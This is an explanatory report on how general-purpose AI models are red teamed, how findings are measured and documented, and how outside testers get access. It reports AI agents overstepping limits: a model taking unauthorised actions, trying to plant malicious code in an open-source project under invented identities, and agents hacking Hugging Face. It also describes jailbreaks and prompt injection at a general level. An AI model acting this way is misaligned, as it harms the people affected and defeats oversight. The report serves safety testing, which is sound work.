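# Red teaming of general-purpose AI models: how it is done, how it is documented, and how far it can be shown to be adequate

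## What red teaming of a general-purpose model is

Red teaming, or adversarial testing, is a structured attempt to make an AI model, or a product built on one, behave in ways its developer does not want. Testers act as attackers, or as ordinary users who run into trouble by accident, and record what they tried and how the model responded. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, such as summarising text and writing computer code, and companies can build it into many products. Developers red team these models mostly before release, to find harmful behaviour before the public does. Under European Union law, some developers must describe their adversarial testing and model adaptations, meaning the changes they make to a trained model's behaviour by training it further.

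Definitions of red teaming vary in scope. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines it most plainly, as probing a system methodically, the way an adversary would. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a 2023 industry paper, includes harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure in its definition. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, uses the same wording and adds that testing should also cover harmless, expected inputs that lead to harmful outputs.

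### The model and the system around it

Developers make a general-purpose model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of information but has not yet been taught which requests to decline.

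Developers then train the model further. Fine-tuning means training it again on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images if the model is to help radiologists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers use both methods for alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as people intend. Through alignment training, a model can learn to refuse certain requests, such as a request for instructions for building a weapon. But it only tends to refuse, and some inputs get around this. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

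A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse, and many safeguards are outside the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Attacking the bare model therefore tests something different from attacking the finished product.

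According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft red teamed both the model and the application when it built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 20 specialists in law, security, engineering and other fields first probed the raw model, without Microsoft's safeguards, and listed the risks they found. More than 50 then attacked the chatbot with its safeguards in place, in weekly rounds. Starting from the earlier list, they still found new risks, because many risks depend on the application.

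### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussia and red pieces its opponent. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers and officials to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans.

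Red teaming entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to look for weaknesses in classified systems. Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team worked at first on conventional security flaws and on ways to fool image classifiers and similar models.

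The first large red-teaming studies of language models date from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind automated the work by having one language model write test questions for a chatbot and a classifier flag the offensive answers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four kinds. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend. Models that drafted 16 replies and offered only the least harmful ones were the hardest to attack at any size, though often because they were evasive.

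According to Majumdar and colleagues, red teaming began in the army as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole plan, and AI companies have narrowed it to a search for flaws in something they have already built. The criticism is fair up to a point, since a team that receives a finished model can no longer usefully ask whether the product needed AI at all. Still, developers generally mean the narrower sense when they report on their red teaming.

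### Benchmarks, capability tests and penetration tests

Red teaming is closely related to several other practices, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. An online shop runs a customer-service assistant on a general-purpose model. The shop's instructions include a staff discount code so that the assistant can recognise it when an employee types it, but the assistant must not reveal the code to anyone.

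A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. The shop could write 200 requests for the code, send them word for word to every model it is thinking of buying, and count the leaks. That makes the models easy to compare, but the requests stay the same whatever the models answer. A red teamer reads each answer and changes approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure kinds of harm already defined, while red teaming can find new ones but takes much more human effort.

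The two methods can also give different results for the same model. Anthropic had earlier shown with fixed tests that prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it safer. When Ganguli and colleagues let people attack freely, models with the prompt were about as easy to break as models without it.

A capability test measures what a model can do, for example whether it has the skills to help with a cyberattack. In the shop's case, it might test whether the model can pick the code out of a long set of instructions, since a model that can't do so won't leak it. Red teaming in the strict sense tests whether somebody can get the model to do something forbidden despite its safeguards. In practice the terms overlap. In 2023 Anthropic had biosecurity experts spend more than 150 hours with its models, and taught them to jailbreak the models, to learn how much help a model could give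 to someone planning a biological attack. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among its examples of red teaming, although the aim was to measure capability.

Penetration testing is the established practice of having authorised experts attack a computer system to find its weaknesses. They usually show they have succeeded by obtaining something they should not be able to get, such as a password, a database or control of a server. A penetration tester would break into the shop's server and read the code from a file, while a red teamer may only need to talk to the assistant through the chat window that every customer uses.

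Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) describe a more serious case in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*. An AI assistant sorts security alerts for a company, and an attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant will later retrieve. If the assistant follows them, it may downgrade a serious incident and never pass it to a human analyst. The system has then failed at its job, even though nobody has stolen a password or touched a server. Allahbakhsh et al. would count this as a successful penetration, provided that the testers have stated a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. Without a threat model, any error by a model could be counted as a security breach.

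Another difference is that a programmer can often fix a vulnerability in ordinary software with a small change to the code, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They nevertheless want AI red teaming and computer security red teaming to merge, because real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. A review they cite suggests that the two professions are far apart. None of the 69 papers it covered on red teams in computer security reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 on AI red teams reported scanning a system for conventional weaknesses.

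Opponents of a merger reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that the wrong structure would hold the field back. For finished products, the case for merging looks stronger than the case against. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, once got into an AI video service through an outdated video-processing component unrelated to the model. The case for merging is weaker for a model on its own, because most of what there is to test is its behaviour.

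### Why generality makes the task hard

A tester of a pocket calculator knows what it is for and can list what might go wrong, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model. The number of possible inputs alone makes it impossible. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 strings of ten words, and although most are nonsense, a model will respond to nonsense as well. Small changes in wording can also matter. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training.

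The model's uses are also open-ended. The same model can help one customer write fiction and another summarise patients' medical records, and a mistake that is trivial in fiction may be dangerous in a medical summary. Finally, harms can take forms that no one had thought to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's outside testers found that GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice.

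Ganguli and colleagues called the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded", and their data support this. Their models were trained partly on computer code, but none of the attacks they observed involved writing harmful programs. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that was not in the collection. When reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks by type, they labeled many of them "Other".

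*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that red teamers mostly try to cover a model's entire "harm surface", and that the field lacks a coherent theory. But there is no complete list of the harms a general-purpose model could cause, so nobody can work out what share of them a test has covered. Testers have to choose which harms to look for, and that choice affects what they find. OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own when it tested GPT-4, but put more weight on misleading pictures and bias when it tested the image generator DALL-E 3.

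### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

The shop might want to know whether anybody can get the discount code out of its assistant. One transcript containing the code shows that somebody can, even if the tester failed 80 times first, followed a hunch, or behaved as no customer would. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof". The shop can act on the result immediately by taking the code out of the assistant's instructions and having its checkout software recognise employees instead. If the tester never gets the code, the shop still doesn't know whether somebody else could.

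The shop might instead want to know how often the assistant gives the code away. To measure this from transcripts, it must first specify which conversations the rate should cover. Suppose it checks 10,000 ordinary customer conversations and finds the code in 2 of them, a rate of 0.02 per cent. It then offers a reward to anyone who can extract the code, and 60 out of 500 attempts succeed, a rate of 12 per cent. Both rates are correct, but they cover different sets of conversations with the same assistant.

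Real measurements also differ widely. Perez and colleagues put half a million automatically written questions to DeepMind's chatbot, and 3.7 per cent of the answers (18,444) were offensive. They then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive answers, and the rate for the same chatbot rose above 40 per cent. By then 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible", because training had led the model to keep asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

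Chouldechova and colleagues compare measuring with a red team to running a medical trial. Doctors care about the survival rate in a trial because of what it suggests about patients outside it, so they must know which patients the trial was meant to represent. Similarly, a red team that wants to measure something must decide in advance what counts as success, what range of goals the attackers have, and under what conditions they work. The shop would have to decide whether half the code counts as a leak, whether it is worried about bargain hunters or professional fraudsters, and how many messages an attacker may send. An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a judge deems achieved under a stated rule for counting attempts. It estimates something beyond the test itself only if these decisions have been made in advance.

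Dividing successes by attempts in the records of a red-teaming exercise gives a misleading success rate. In the Anthropic study, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers made about 80 per cent of the attacks, and some workers, who were paid by the task, filled in the same template repeatedly. An overall success rate would therefore largely reflect the habits of a small group of workers. Comparisons between the models are more reliable, because Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random, did not tell them which model they had, and adjusted for differences in the workers' skill.

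The results of a search can still be used to build a measurement. OpenAI concedes that red teaming alone does not show how likely a harmful output is, and uses its findings as "seeds" for a larger, labelled set of test cases. Microsoft used the examples from Bing Chat in the same way. The shop could take its one successful transcript, write several hundred variations on it, run each of them many times and count the leaks. That would give it a leak rate for one family of requests, but no information about approaches its testers never tried.

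## Human red teaming organised by the developer

Developers run many red-teaming campaigns themselves. They choose the testers, who may be their own staff, outside experts or paid crowdworkers, and decide what the testers attack and what happens to the results.

Ahmad and colleagues divide OpenAI's campaigns into four steps. The company first decides which risks to examine and who should examine them, then chooses the version of the model the testers will attack. Next, it gives the testers instructions, access to the model and a format for their notes. Finally, it sorts the results and turns some of them into repeatable tests.

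### Planning a campaign

OpenAI starts planning with a threat model, which sets out what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. Its staff choose the first topics because they have seen the early test results and know how the company trained the model. Outside experts then add topics or make the existing ones more specific.

Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the team's attacks using five elements: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the actor's methods, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact. In one example, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's emails, and the actor is a scammer who sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. Language models often fail to distinguish instructions from other text,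 so the assistant may put a malicious link in its summary. If the user clicks the link, the scammer may be able to steal data or install malware.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise planners to start with the impact of an attack and work backwards, even though the impact comes last in the attack itself. A team that starts with its favourite techniques may find plenty of odd behaviour that would never hurt anyone. Planners should also consider what the model can do. Some attackers disguise a request by encoding it, for instance, but a small model may not understand the encoded text, so testing it this way would probably waste time.

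The actor may also be an ordinary user with no bad intentions. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it. In one operation, Microsoft's testers asked an image generator for office scenes with a secretary and a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, to see whether the pictures followed stereotypes. In other operations, the testers played someone who was grieving or thinking of self-harm while talking to chatbots.

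### Testers, instructions and records

OpenAI chooses testers to suit the topics. Its own staff can start early and work with confidential material, but outsiders may have knowledge that the company lacks. Scientists, for example, helped to assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. The company must also decide which version of the model to give testers. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, while testing the finished product shows what users could get it to do.

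The instructions usually describe the model, its known limitations and its safeguards, and list the risks that matter most to the company. How testers access the model also affects the results. With an API, which lets one program send requests to another, they can automate part of the work. Testing the consumer product gives a better idea of what ordinary users will experience. OpenAI has also used platforms that display several answers side by side. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a chat window encourages people to explore, while a form designed for labelling data steers them towards set tasks.

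For each finding, testers typically record the prompt and the answer, the type of harm, a risk rating and their reasons for the rating. Without the reasons, OpenAI's staff might not understand why a chemist, for example, was alarmed by an answer that looked harmless to others.

### Repairs and repeated rounds

After a campaign, OpenAI's staff compare the findings with the company's rules for its models. Some findings show behaviour that clearly breaks a rule. If no rule applies, the company has to decide whether to write one or to change the model's behaviour without one. Outside testers sometimes disagree with the company about what is acceptable, and when the developer organises the campaign, it makes the final decision.

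OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3 shows how a developer can turn red teamers' findings into a test. Testers exploring freely found ways to obtain misleading pictures, sexually explicit images and images of self-harm. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts from the ones they had written. It used this larger set to check whether the language model that passes users' requests to the image generator refused or rewrote any request that broke the rules, as it was supposed to.

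At Microsoft, the red team looks for problems and the product teams fix them. After the red team broke into an AI video service through an outdated component, its developers updated the component and cut it off from the internal network so that a similar flaw would do less damage. Harmful answers are harder to fix, because testers may not know why a prompt worked or which other prompts would have the same effect.

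Repairs can fail or create new problems, so testers need to attack again afterwards. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call "break-fix cycles". OpenAI also keeps old attacks for use on later models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model was checked against jailbreaks from earlier periods of testing. Such a check can show that known weaknesses are still fixed, but finding new ones takes new attacks. Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming as a mere performance unless the organisation tracks the problems, prioritises them, fixes them and verifies the fixes.

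### Two early campaigns

Ganguli and colleagues describe in detail a red teaming campaign that Anthropic ran from November 2021 to June 2022. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers through two online marketplaces for paid work, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. It asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They could choose their own topics, but had to stick to one topic per attack and describe their plan before they started.

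Most conversations lasted between one and four turns. At each turn the assistant gave two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Having a second answer doubled the chance of seeing a harmful one. Anthropic used the workers' choices to train a second model that scored answers for harmlessness, and then used the scores to make its chatbots safer, so nobody had to write a separate report on each problem before the findings could be used in training.

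Workers considered about 35 per cent of their attacks successful, although reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a success. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics. Attempts to get advice on lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct succeeded more often than other common types of attack, perhaps because they were subtler. In 916 attacks in the full collection, workers sought personal information, but some of the addresses the assistant supplied were invented. Anthropic paid the workers at least $60,000 in total, and Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the whole project, including engineering and computing, cost at least ten times as much.

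OpenAI relied on more than 50 experts to test GPT-4, and began recruiting them in August 2022, the month the model finished training. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, economics, law and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model and later ones with some safeguards, and OpenAI repeated the testing as it added more safeguards. The experts found the base model of little use because it was hard to draw out the behaviour they were looking for.

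OpenAI's tests, including the experts' work, showed that an early version could help users plan attacks and find websites selling illegal goods. Some versions evaded the question of whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse many harmful requests and built classifiers to help enforce the company's rules. It reports that the released version was much safer but that many risks remained. OpenAI chose the published examples to illustrate particular problems, so they do not show how common those problems were.

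### A campaign in 2026

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family of three models in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes testing by four private red-teaming organisations, which had access from June 3 and worked for more than a month. OpenAI had long-standing relationships with these organisations, so testers could build on what they had learned from earlier models. They combined attacks by human experts with automated methods. This description gives no headcount or total hours, which makes it difficult to compare the campaign's size with those of the earlier campaigns.

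The four organisations looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. To qualify, an attack had to produce forbidden answers to several test requests about biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI then tried qualifying attacks on longer hacking tasks, because it was most concerned about jailbreaks that keep working over many steps.

The testers had more information than a real attacker would. One of GPT-5.6's safeguards is a separate model that reads conversations and blocks dangerous answers, and the testers could read its reasoning. They could also see immediately how OpenAI's classifiers had labelled each attempt. This let them search for weak points much more systematically than an ordinary customer could.

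OpenAI says it dealt with all the hired testers' findings before the launch. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the safeguards separately, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its testing and expected to find more. Fixing every attack the hired testers reported was evidently not enough to remove this type of weakness.

### Free exploration and fixed goals

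The testers of GPT-5.6 had a fixed goal, while Anthropic's crowdworkers could try almost anything. If the online shop with the secret discount code asks testers to extract the code from its assistant, they may find a dozen ways to do it and never notice that the assistant also promises refunds the shop does not offer. Testers who are free to look for anything embarrassing may notice the refunds but might spend only ten minutes on the code.

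Ahmad and colleagues recommend open-ended instructions for discovering new risks. For example, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. A test for forbidden content could easily have missed this, since the words themselves might have been harmless. Once testers had found the problem, OpenAI could build a test to check whether the model kept to its assigned voice. When OpenAI wants more structured results, it can specify the topics, the threat models and the format of the findings.

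Free exploration also has gaps, because testers may all overlook the same thing. For example, the attack that Anthropic's staff found and the crowdworkers missed was to ask a model trained with human feedback to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues did not suggest particular kinds of attack in the instructions because they feared discouraging creativity. They later proposed combining free exploration with a list of attack types. Exploring first makes sense, since it can add items to the list.

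### Experts and crowdworkers

Crowdworkers can produce attacks in large numbers and need no special training to recognise an insult, but they may not be able to judge a technical answer. For example, judging whether a model's explanation of how to build a bomb is correct takes some knowledge of explosives, and Anthropic didn't know which of its workers had such knowledge. Microsoft has brought in specialists when neither its red team nor a language model could assess an answer.

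Experts also overlook some risks. OpenAI chose the GPT-4 testers for their research or professional experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company acknowledges that this selection probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. Anthropic's crowdworkers were not representative of the public either. Among the 115 who answered a survey, 66 per cent had at least a college degree, about twice the proportion in the US population.

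A narrow group of testers may also miss problems in other languages. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, then tested them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. However, all four languages are well represented in written text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that less common languages need further study. They also say that testers should consider what counts as harmful in different cultures.

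Ahmad and colleagues warn that experts hired to test a model may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business from early access to it. They also expect that testers will need more knowledge to judge the answers as models improve.

The Anthropic and OpenAI campaigns cannot show whether crowdworkers or experts find more problems for the money, because the campaigns involved different models and instructions. Still, the two groups' difference in knowledge suggests that crowdworkers could look for harms that any user would recognise, while experts concentrate on answers that only a specialist can assess.

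### Models, products and people

Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies mostly test individual models and neglect the products, organisations and people around them. They want both micro-level red teaming of the model and macro-level red teaming of the whole system, from the first idea to its retirement. At the design stage, for instance, the red team would ask how people might come to rely too heavily on the system and whether anyone would notice if it failed. Engineers would work alongside policy experts, ethicists and people who know the field where the system will be used.

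Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed industry practice and research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

Microsoft's experience supports the case for testing whole products. In one operation, its red team got an AI application to reveal some of its internal functions, tricked it into writing a program that used them, and ran the program to extract users' private data. An attack on the model alone could not have exposed that data. Conversely, an attack that works on the model alone may fail against a product with good filters.

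Developers still have good reasons to test the model separately. They cannot examine every product that other companies will build on it, and a weakness in the model may affect all of those products. A strong filter in a finished product can also hide the model's weaknesses from testers. OpenAI runs some of its safety tests without the safeguards, to check that the model itself behaves well enough.

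A developer that sells both a model and a chatbot therefore needs to test both. Testing both would answer part of Majumdar and colleagues' objection, but the effects on people would still be hard to test. A red teamer can play a grieving user for an afternoon, but this won't show how months of conversations with a chatbot would affect someone who is really grieving.

### Effects on testers

Red teamers may spend their working days trying to get a model to produce hateful or violent material, and then have to read it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can harm testers psychologically and make them less productive, and they are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. They call for mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers must be able to step away when they need to.

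Before its campaign, Anthropic consulted specialists in protecting workers from harmful content. It warned the crowdworkers about what they might see, told them to choose only topics they could tolerate and encouraged them to take breaks. It took extra care with the reviewers, who read conversations written by others. They could preview a conversation and skip it, and could use a shared chat channel to talk to one another and to the researchers. Anthropic paid the reviewers by the hour so that they would not feel pressure to meet a quota.

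The reviewers also rated their feelings from 0 to 4. The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive", and some wrote that they enjoyed the work. These results are reassuring but limited, because Anthropic received only 49 responses, from 15 people, and anyone who found the work distressing may have stopped responding or left.

Measures that protect testers can leave gaps in the testing. Child abuse and self-harm were among the less common topics in Anthropic's sample, possibly because workers were free to avoid them, so the small number of attacks is not evidence that the models handled these topics well. To cover them thoroughly, a developer has to find willing testers and support them properly. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automated methods will reduce how much of this material people have to read.

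## Testing by people outside the developer's control

A developer that organises its own red teaming decides which findings count and what to tell the public about them. Outsiders can check its work, but most depend on the developer for things such as early access or permission to publish.

| Type of tester | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Who may publish | Can the developer edit or delay findings? |
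|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The institute, within the access the developer grants | The government | The institute and the developer, though some findings stay secret | Often, for tests before release |
| Evaluator under agreement | The developer and the evaluator | Usually the developer | Both, on agreed terms | Often, for tests before release |
| Entrant in a public competition | The organiser | The organiser | The organiser | Depends on the organiser's agreements |
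| Entrant in a developer's bounty programme | The developer | The developer | Often only the developer | Yes, sometimes indefinitely |
| Uninvited researcher | The researcher | The researcher | The researcher | No, but it can close the researcher's account |

### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that it can measure dangerous skills directly. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

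The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had similar access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports Anthropic's 2025 statement that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and data from its classifiers. The researchers' findings led to changes in Anthropic's defences. In cyber tests in 2026, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards off, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer.

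Neither institute has financial ties to OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's grading of AI companies on safety. OpenAI does give outside testers free credits for running its models. OpenAI also says that some testers, including the two institutes, prefer to keep some of their full findings private, so it is not always the developer who decides to withhold them.

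Even so, the institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although comparable US organisations had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this had never happened to AISI with a major model. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that AISI would not get either company's new models. In October the UK's AI minister said that access would continue after a White House hold, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. A government tester can therefore lose access for political reasons even if it doesn't need the developer's money.

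### Evaluators working under agreement

Private evaluators tend to specialise. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, Apollo Research tested whether the model would deceive people or deliberately underperform, SecureBio tested its biological capabilities, and Irregular tested its hacking skills. Developers decide whom to invite but may let the evaluators choose their methods. According to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's outside testers chose their own methods, but the company's staff rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports.

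OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say payment never depends on the results. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back may hesitate to embarrass the company. "You have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely if they test the released model independently. Findings from before the release fall under a non-disclosure agreement, so evaluators need the company's approval to publish them and may have to accept cuts. OpenAI also makes the final decision on what to include about their work in its system card, the document that describes a model and its tests. It shows evaluators its summaries beforehand so that they can correct factual errors.

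Readers of an edited report usually can't tell whether anything important is missing. METR dealt with this problem in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) begins by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions.

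### Public competitions and bounties

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions in which anyone can attack AI models. A speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security* explains that these models include some that developers have not yet released.

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and AISI held a month-long competition in which people tried to get AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks, to break their rules. The organisers specified 44 harmful behaviours, introduced them in four waves and did not tell participants which model they were attacking. They awarded $171,800 in prizes. According to Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*, nearly 2,000 people took part. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which 62,000, or about 3.4 per cent, succeeded. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) later published the results in a research paper, *Security Challenges in AI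 Agent Deployment*.

A larger competition took place in November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in 12 days, and broke them 157,308 times. The success rate per message ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once. At that rate, a team of five people picked at random would have about a one in five chance of including nobody who could break any model. Some of the others may have given up early, but a large crowd still seems useful mainly because it is likely to include a few skilled attackers.

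Gray Swan publishes the results itself, but it also works with the companies whose models it tests. For example, OpenAI had Gray Swan test how well GPT-6 Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads.

Developers usually run their own bounty programmes. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five questions about biological risks. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants in either programme must agree to keep their findings confidential. The Future of Life Institute found no public bounty programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

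### Researchers who test released models

Anyone with an account can attack a released model, and outside researchers can choose what to test and publish what they find. In June 2026 the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*. Its researchers made hundreds of thousands of attempts, using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models then voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both Anthropic models resisted most attacks. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's answers, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Franco (2026), who heads the institute's AI security lab, later extended the study to Fable 5.1.

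Independent researchers do not need a developer's approval, but they can usually test only the version customers use, with its filters in place. Usage limits may leave them with too few results for reliable statistics. They also start testing after release, so the public has already been exposed to any danger they find.

### What access lets a tester conclude

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to a model, information about it, and time to test it. It divides access into three kinds.

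With black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs. Developers may also show them the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, or turn off its filters. Some provide a helpful-only version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. This helps testers tell whether a model can't do something or merely refuses. But black-box testers can't rule out a jailbreak, however many inputs they try.

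Grey-box access gives testers some view of the model's internal workings and some control over it. They can see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words and how its filters respond to a message, and they may also be able to fine-tune it on their own data. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a black-box tester may never see it, but a tester who can read the probabilities can estimate how likely it is. Fine-tuning can bring out skills that prompting doesn't, so testers can better judge the most the model could do.

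With white-box access, testers can examine and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes would affect the model's output. This can reveal dangerous skills and hidden behaviour that testers would miss if they only asked questions. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from models whose weights are public. They know of no outside evaluator who has tried it on a closed model.

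Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels:

- **Access Level 1** consists of black-box access, basic information such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, and at least 20 business days. Testers can give only basic assurance, since they will probably find only obvious weaknesses. This may be enough for a minor update.
- **Access Level 2** adds grey-box access and a detailed description of the developer's own test methods. Testers can design attacks for particular safeguards and give a more reliable estimate of the model's abilities. This suits a model that is much more capable than earlier ones.
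- **Access Level 3** adds white-box access, full reports of internal tests, and more than 20 business days. Testers can check the developer's claims against its records and look for abilities the model may be hiding. This suits cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer Level 2. In their view, Level 1 is the minimum under the EU's code of practice, which calls for outside evaluators, but developers often fail to meet even its time requirement.

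### Time and resources

AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days to test models, down from weeks. Many also had to share one connection to a model with other testers, and hit its usage limits before they could finish thorough tests.

Good tests can be expensive too. Someone asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, to build a harder cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that this would mean buying the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each and bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

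The Future of Life Institute's comparisons from November 2025 and July 2026 show large differences between developers. Each period in the table below is the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release.

| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: AISI and Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.7: AISI; period not given |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: nine named organisations; 2–3 weeks | GPT-5.5: five named organisations and other red teamers; 2–3 weeks |
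| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: unnamed testers; 3–5 weeks | Gemini 3.1 Pro: three named organisations; 2–3 weeks |
| Meta | Llama 4: none reported | Muse Spark: eight named organisations; period not given |
| xAI | Grok 4: unnamed testers; more than 5 weeks | Grok 4.1: none reported |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: a Chinese government-linked academy; period not given | GLM-5: no outside testing before release |
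| DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | None reported | None reported |

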